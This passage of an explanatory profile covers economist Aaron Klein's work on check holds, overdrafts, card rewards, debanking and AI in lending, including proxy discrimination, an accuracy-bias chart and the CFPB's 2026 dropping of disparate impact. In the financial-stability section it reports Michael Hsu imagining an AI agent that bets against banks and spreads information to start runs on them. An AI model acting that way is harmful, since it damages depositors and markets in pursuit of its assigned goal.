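The first and last of these are good points. The 40 percent fall is less persuasive, because it came years after banks had switched to electronic images and Klein doesn't show that faster processing caused it. Early access to wages doesn't prove much about checks either, since a forged check is a different risk from an employer's electronic payment. The credit unions' complaint is relevant to the test in the law, because regulators may have little room to shorten the hold if banks still need several days to learn that a check is bad. Nobody can settle that without current data on returned checks, which is a good reason to conduct the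 review Klein asked for.

Most public comments supported him. Better Markets (2024), Dennis Kelleher's group, wrote that delays transfer wealth from low-income people and small businesses to banks, check cashers and payday lenders. The general counsel of the CFPB (2025) replied on January 8 that every comment supported opening a rulemaking, though one opposed shorter holds. He wrote that the director agreed "the time has come" to do the analysis, but he also acknowledged that check fraud raised complex issues.

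It was a success for a petition from one scholar, but it had no practical effect. The CFPB can't change the rule without the Fed, and the bureau's leadership changed within weeks. According to Fetterman, the Fed had not answered as of June 23, 2026, more than 20 months after Klein wrote. Fetterman urged Warsh to respond and begin a rulemaking.

Some in Congress want longer holds instead. Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, has introduced a bill that would let banks hold checks and incoming wire transfers for longer when they reasonably suspect fraud. Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues (2026) note that the bill sets no maximum hold and leaves the length to the Fed and the CFPB. A bank would need specific signs of fraud in the transaction, so the bill wouldn't rule out faster access to ordinary deposits. But it shows how much the debate has shifted from payment delays to fraud.

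### Overdrafts, card rewards and closed accounts

Klein's research on overdrafts grew out of the same problem. In March 2021 he published "A few small banks have become overdraft giants," about a handful of small banks that relied on overdraft fees for much of their income. This did not fit the usual view in Washington that small banks treat customers better than large ones do. Several of the largest banks later cut their fees or added grace periods, and Klein estimates that the changes save customers $5 billion a year. He has since criticized credit unions, which are nonprofits, for charging the same fees.

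Klein has written about how credit card rewards affect people who may never pay a bank fee. When a customer uses a card, the shop pays a fee, and the customer's bank returns part of it as points or cash. Shops cover the fee by raising prices for everyone, so someone who pays cash pays the higher price and gets nothing back, while a wealthier customer with a premium card gets a reward. Klein and Justin Schardin, a former colleague at the Bipartisan Policy Center, made this argument in "Credit card rewards subsidize the wealthy," published in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management in June 2025. The size of the transfer depends on how much of the fee shops pass on in prices, which is hard to measure.

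Klein studied China as an example of a country that had largely skipped cards. People there pay by scanning a code with phone apps, chiefly Alipay and WeChat Pay. In a 2019 paper he asked whether this was the future, and in a 2020 paper he called it a "revolution." His tone had changed by November 2021, when he published "China's payments u-turn: Government over technology." His chapter in a 2022 Brookings book discussed what other countries could learn from the Chinese reforms.

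In February 2025 he returned to the Senate Banking Committee to testify on "debanking," the closing or refusal of bank accounts. Many of the complaints at the time came from conservatives and cryptocurrency companies. In *Investigating the Real Impacts of Debanking in America*, Klein (2025) treated debanking as a wider problem of access and called a bank account "a prerequisite to full participation in America's economy." He had made a similar argument for years about legal cannabis shops, which struggle to keep accounts.

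In most of this work, Klein argues that old systems make poorer people pay tens of billions of dollars for basic services that richer people get free. He calls this a "reverse Robin Hood" problem. For example, a two-day hold may cost $70 to someone with $40 in the bank but nothing to someone with $5,000. The argument is convincing for overdrafts and check cashing, where people who are short of money pay the fees directly. It is less direct for card rewards, where it depends on shop prices.

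His remedies aren't always fully consistent. In March 2025 he and Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America wrote for Brookings about the Fed's plan to lower the fees that shops pay on debit cards. They wanted the Fed to exempt basic accounts that don't allow overdrafts, so that large banks would have a reason to offer them. Yet Klein's argument against card rewards is based on the harm that such fees do to shoppers. The exemption is defensible because the money would support cheap accounts instead of rewards, but shoppers would still be paying for those accounts.

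### Outside work

Klein has run a one-person consulting business since 2013. In his Brookings Institution profile and CV, he discloses work as an expert witness and as an outside economist for the National Homebuyers Fund. He also advises investment firms, including Raymond James and Susquehanna, and takes part in expert networks such as Gerson Lehrman Group, AlphaSights and Guidepoint. These networks connect investors with specialists, usually for paid conversations. He lists one post, a seat on a JPMorgan Chase consumer advisory board, as unpaid.

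Groups with an interest in the conclusions published several of his earlier papers. The Dollar Coin Alliance published his 2013 case for replacing the dollar bill with a coin. In 2015, a campaign against subsidized foreign airlines, backed by U.S. airlines, published his paper on how foreign subsidies had hurt American shipbuilding. In 2017, when Klein was already at Brookings, Community Blight Solutions, which promoted clear plastic boarding for empty houses, published two of his papers, including one comparing that product with plywood.

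Brookings states beside his petition that its authors' findings are their own and that donations don't influence them. That answers a concern about the institution's donors, but the statement doesn't mention authors' private clients. Investors pay for informed views on what regulators will do, and Klein tries to influence what regulators do, so his clients are relevant to readers of his policy work. The JPMorgan seat raises a similar question, though his main proposals would cost large banks money. The industry papers deserve more caution than his payments research because their publishers stood to gain if readers agreed.

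## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

Klein came to artificial intelligence (AI) through ordinary problems in banking. In September 2017 he wrote for CNBC about the number of errors in credit reports. In April 2018 Brookings published "How new technologies can enhance anti-money laundering efforts and provide financial access," which he wrote with Karen Gifford and Michael Barr, the former head of the Treasury's reform team. He then made most of his argument about AI in two papers on lending, which he contributed to separate Brookings series on AI policy in April 2019 and July 2020.

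He also has a background in statistics. His Brookings CV lists a 2001 article, "Data Without Variables," published with Joel Levine and James Mathews in the Journal of Mathematical Sociology, and a 2022 paper with Levine on alternatives to linear regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data. Klein doesn't mention the 2001 article in either AI paper, so there's no good reason to treat it as the origin of his interest in AI.

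### Lending law and the digital footprint

Klein's 2019 Brookings paper, *Credit denial in the age of AI*, starts from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by characteristics including race, sex, national origin, age, marital status and receipt of public assistance. When he wrote, a lender could break the act in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by charging women more. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Under the CFPB's definition, a harmful rule was still legal if it met "a legitimate business need" that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Predicting who will repay is such a need, so lenders could use income, debt and credit history, although all three correlate with race and sex.

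AI greatly increases the number of facts that a lender can use. Klein's main example is research by Manju Puri of Duke University and her colleagues on people who applied for credit to complete an online purchase. According to Klein, five facts that cost the lender nothing predicted repayment better than a traditional credit score:

- whether the customer used a Mac or a PC
- whether the device was a phone, a tablet or a computer
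- the time of day (3 a.m. was a bad sign)
- the email provider (Gmail users were better risks than Hotmail users)
- whether the customer's name was part of the email address

Klein wrote that each of these correlates with a protected characteristic, and that an American bank probably couldn't legally use any of them. Other economists have shown that people with names common among Black Americans face discrimination, so a Black applicant might have a good reason to leave their name out of an email address. The result comes from online shopping, so it is weaker evidence about mortgages. Borrowers could also learn to open a Gmail account before applying.

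Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't solve the problem. Klein cites work by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, the law professor who had disagreed with him about insurers in 2014, on what they call "proxy discrimination," in which a neutral fact predicts an outcome at least partly because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Suppose Mac owners repay more often. This may be because people who can afford a Mac have savings, but also because Mac owners are disproportionately white and white families have more wealth on average. A model with no data on race or family wealth will give Mac ownership extra weight because it stands in for both. If programmers remove Mac ownership from the data, the model may recover the same information from shopping habits or favorite films. Schwarcz considers this "virtually inevitable" when a protected characteristic helps to predict risk and the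 model has no more direct source for the same information.

### The duty to give reasons

Federal law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. The explanation helps the applicant do better next time, and it leaves a record that regulators can check for discrimination. Klein sees two difficulties for AI. Some models reach a decision in a way that a person can't trace, so the lender has no honest reason to give. Others may produce a reason that no bank would want to put in a letter.

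Divorce is a leading cause of default, and a model with access to someone's bank records and web searches might detect an affair. Klein asked readers to imagine the bank mailing that finding to the customer's home. The law protects married and single people from discrimination, but he thought it unclear whether it protects a married person if a computer predicts they will divorce. In 2025 he said bankers had told him that their models for flagging credit risks had turned out to be detecting divorces.

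### A chart that starts from today's system

In *Reducing bias in AI-based financial services*, a July 2020 Brookings paper, Klein proposed a chart to help policymakers judge new lending models. The vertical axis shows accuracy and the horizontal axis shows bias, with less bias to the right. Today's lending system is at the point where the axes cross, so a regulator would compare a new model with the lending people get now rather than with a perfect system.

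| Quadrant | Accuracy | Bias | Klein's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, top right | Higher | Lower | Judging borrowers by their bank balances over time |
| II, top left | Higher | Higher | Using television habits that reveal race or sex |
| III, bottom left | Lower | Higher | Feeding a model bad data, or valuing fast approvals over sound loans |
| IV, bottom right | Lower | Lower | Banning genetic data in some insurance, or sex in car insurance |

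Klein chose this starting point because he thinks the present system is already heavily biased. His evidence is the FICO score, which most US lenders use and which is computed from credit reports. Among people trying to buy a home, white buyers scored 57 points higher on average than Black buyers and 33 points higher than Hispanic buyers. More than one in five Black buyers scored below 620, compared with one in nine Hispanic buyers and one in nineteen white buyers. Lenders and regulators accept FICO anyway, while a new model has to pass the disparate-impact test. Klein calls this a double standard that protects the older and possibly worse method. The CFPB's definition had no exception for old scores, so the protection he describes existed only in practice.

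A lower average score can reflect less family wealth and a higher real risk of default, so the gaps don't prove that the score is inaccurate. They would still be an injustice, but a different one from an inaccurate score, and Klein uses "bias" for both. His chart requires a single measure of bias, and he doesn't choose one. A regulator could measure the gap in approvals, or how often a lender rejects people who would have repaid. The same model might be on the right of the chart by one measure and on the left by the other.

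He was firmest about quadrant II. Because the starting point is so biased, he wrote, "we should not tolerate the introduction of increased bias." He conceded that a large gain in accuracy for slightly more bias would be tempting, and he expected the industry to ask for it. He also had reservations about some uses of AI in quadrant I. A model might detect cancer from a customer's medical payments and searches, predict default better than FICO, and be less biased overall, but Klein doubted that the public would want lenders to charge people more for being ill. Lawmakers could ban the use of such information, but a model can find proxies for whatever they prohibit.

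### How a fairer model could break the law

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants for car loans. Using FICO scores, it approves 700 of the white applicants and 450 of the Black applicants, and 6 percent of its borrowers default. It then tries an AI model that approves 720 white and 560 Black applicants, with a default rate of 5 percent. The gap in approval rates falls from 25 percentage points to 16 and the lender loses less money, so the model belongs in quadrant I.

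Under the 2020 rules, the lender could still have lost in court. A judge would have compared Black and white applicants under the new model, and the 16-point gap could count as harm. The lender would have answered that it needed to predict repayment. But if an expert showed that the model worked equally well without one variable, the customer's type of phone, and approved 600 Black applicants without it, the lender could have met its need with less harm. It would therefore have broken the law, even though its new model was fairer than the one it replaced. The lender probably wouldn't have been sued if it had kept using FICO.

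This supports Klein's complaint that the law ignored improvement. But the test was also useful, because it would have pushed the lender from 560 approvals to 600. If the problem is that nobody tests FICO, regulators could test it too. A regulator who used only Klein's chart would give the lender credit for stopping at 560. Klein saw this danger and warned that merely requiring new models to beat today's system would open "a Pandora's box of new problems." He didn't propose a legal standard to replace the old one, but asked for a wider debate about how much bias people would accept in return for progress.

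Microsoft funded the Brookings initiative that published the paper, and Apple, Facebook and IBM gave Brookings general support. Brookings attached a donor disclaimer like the one beside his payments petition. Technology companies stood to gain if lenders bought more AI, so the funding is relevant to Klein's argument against holding new technology to a higher standard than old. But his rule against added bias would have cost those companies some sales.

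### Cash-flow underwriting

Klein's favorite example of a better method is cash-flow underwriting, in which lenders judge borrowers by the money moving through their bank accounts over time. FICO scores depend heavily on whether someone has borrowed before and paid on time, so they work badly for people with little credit history. A bank balance gives more direct evidence of whether a person can afford a payment. Klein reported that a preliminary analysis by FinRegLab, a research group, found that cash-flow data predicted repayment better than FICO, and that the two together predicted it best.

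The method also had a legal advantage. Bank balances correlate with race because income and wealth do, but regulators already accepted income as a factor. The method fits Schwarcz's account of proxies too, because the type of computer someone uses adds less to a model's predictions when the model has direct evidence of their finances. This is the most practical part of Klein's case for AI, although the method can't help people without bank accounts. He has also acknowledged the loss of privacy. For instance, a car dealer who could see a customer's balance might bargain harder over the price.

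### Can anyone appeal against an algorithm?

Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, raised a good objection with Klein in the October 2025 Brookings podcast *Will AI democratize financial services?* She said that people know about FICO and can check their scores and dispute mistakes. But if an AI decided that she was a bad risk because she was a Black woman who shopped often, she said, she wouldn't know whom to turn to.

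Klein replied that the right to dispute a score helps less than it seems to. Another Aaron Klein, in New Jersey, hadn't paid a cell phone bill, and the debt held down the economist's own score for ten years. He said he was "absolutely powerless" to remove it. In his view, credit bureaus have little reason to fix such errors, because accuracy costs money and lenders care mainly about whether a thousand borrowers with scores of 750 repay more often than a thousand with scores of 700. If one Aaron Klein's score is too low and the other's is too high, the average barely changes. In the 2020 paper he had written that one in five people may have a material error in their credit report.

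Klein went too far in saying that the bureaus have "no legal requirement for accuracy." The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and to investigate disputes. His story suggests only that the law is weakly enforced. The story also doesn't address Turner Lee's point about opaque models. An AI that used the same credit reports would still take in the New Jersey phone bill, and the customer might never learn that it mattered. Klein's reply works better as an argument for cash-flow data, which comes from the bank's own records.

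He also called FICO itself a "pretty dumb" AI, because nobody can say how opening a new card will affect a particular score. In 2020, however, he had contrasted AI with traditional scoring.

### Greenhouses instead of sandboxes

Turner Lee asked Klein about regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try new products under relaxed rules for a limited time. The Trump administration favored them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Klein thought sandboxes had worked fairly well in Britain, where regulators monitored them and firms faced consequences. He was less sure about sandboxes in American states such as Arizona, because financial products need scale and a state can't easily limit a product to its own residents.

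He prefers to call his version a "greenhouse." A company would test its product in a controlled setting where regulators and consumer groups could look in. Customers would know that the product was experimental and would have to consent. The company could offer the product to everyone if it worked and, as in a drug trial, would have some legal protection if it failed.

Giving consumer groups access is a useful addition, but otherwise the greenhouse resembles the British sandbox that Klein praised. He left the hard details open, including who would decide whether a trial had succeeded and who would compensate customers if it failed. Consent also has limits. Some car insurers already offer lower rates to drivers who let the company track their phones, and Klein admitted that drivers who refuse may pay more.

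He said Biden's officials fell into "analysis paralysis" and protected the status quo by trying nothing new. He made a similar complaint about friends on the left who call the present system unjust but fear changing it. He thought Trump's officials wanted innovation without protection, especially for cryptocurrency. He also objected to the defunding of the CFPB, comparing it to taking police off the beat, which would reduce crime reports but not crime.

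### Financial stability and White House policy

Klein's work on AI also extends beyond lending. On June 6–7, 2024, Brookings and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) held a conference on AI and financial stability. In Brookings' *Strengthening our understanding of AI's potential risks and rewards*, Klein and Sandra Lee, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, wrote that the council had listed AI as a vulnerability for the first time in its 2023 annual report.

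Their Brookings summary, *AI and financial stability*, mostly records what other people said. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, warned that firms relying on the same data and algorithms would behave as a herd, as happened before 2008. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, imagined that an AI agent told to maximize stock returns might bet against several banks and then spread information to start runs on them. Lisa Rice, chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance, wanted such technology tested thoroughly before companies released it.

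Speaking about regulators' own use of AI, Klein recalled that in 2007 regulators had said banks were safer than ever because none were failing. He asked whether an AI would have responded differently. It could easily have responded the same way, since a model that learned from years without bank failures might have been just as confident.

He also contributed to three Brookings group commentaries on White House AI policy. Two covered Biden's 2023 executive order, one just after it appeared and one a year later, and the third covered Trump's Action Plan. The October 2025 podcast is the latest item on AI in his CV. The CV runs to January 2026, and its last entries are pieces on the Federal Reserve and payments.

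### The end of the CFPB's disparate-impact rule

The law that Klein criticized in 2020 has since changed. On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB proposed a matching change to its lending rule that November and adopted it in April 2026, despite more than 60,000 comments, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers.

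Since July 21, 2026, the rule has stated that the 1974 act doesn't cover disparate impact. A lender that uses a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to help or hurt a protected group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its examinations and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

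Rice's organization sued in May to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed a second case on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, one of their legal representatives. Neither court appears to have ruled yet. Disparate impact still applies to mortgages because the Supreme Court upheld it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and some states apply it to other loans. Borrowers can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the 1974 act. In Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a law firm advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

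For car loans and credit cards, the CFPB has removed the double standard Klein described, by dropping the test for every model. The hypothetical lender could use its new model without risking action by the bureau. But it could also use one that approved 740 white and 380 Black applicants with fewer defaults, as long as nobody intended the result. Klein said society should refuse that trade. The new rule doesn't cover most of the proxies that worried him and Schwarcz, because they are unintentional. Lenders must still explain refusals, and with the test gone, that duty is more important than it was when Klein wrote about it in 2019.

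The change may also help to test his claim that fear of disparate-impact suits kept lenders using FICO. If he was right, lenders should now adopt other methods faster, at least for loans outside housing. If they don't, habit and the cost of switching probably mattered more. The evidence will be hard to interpret while the lawsuits continue, because a lender that builds a new model today may have to defend it under the old standard later.
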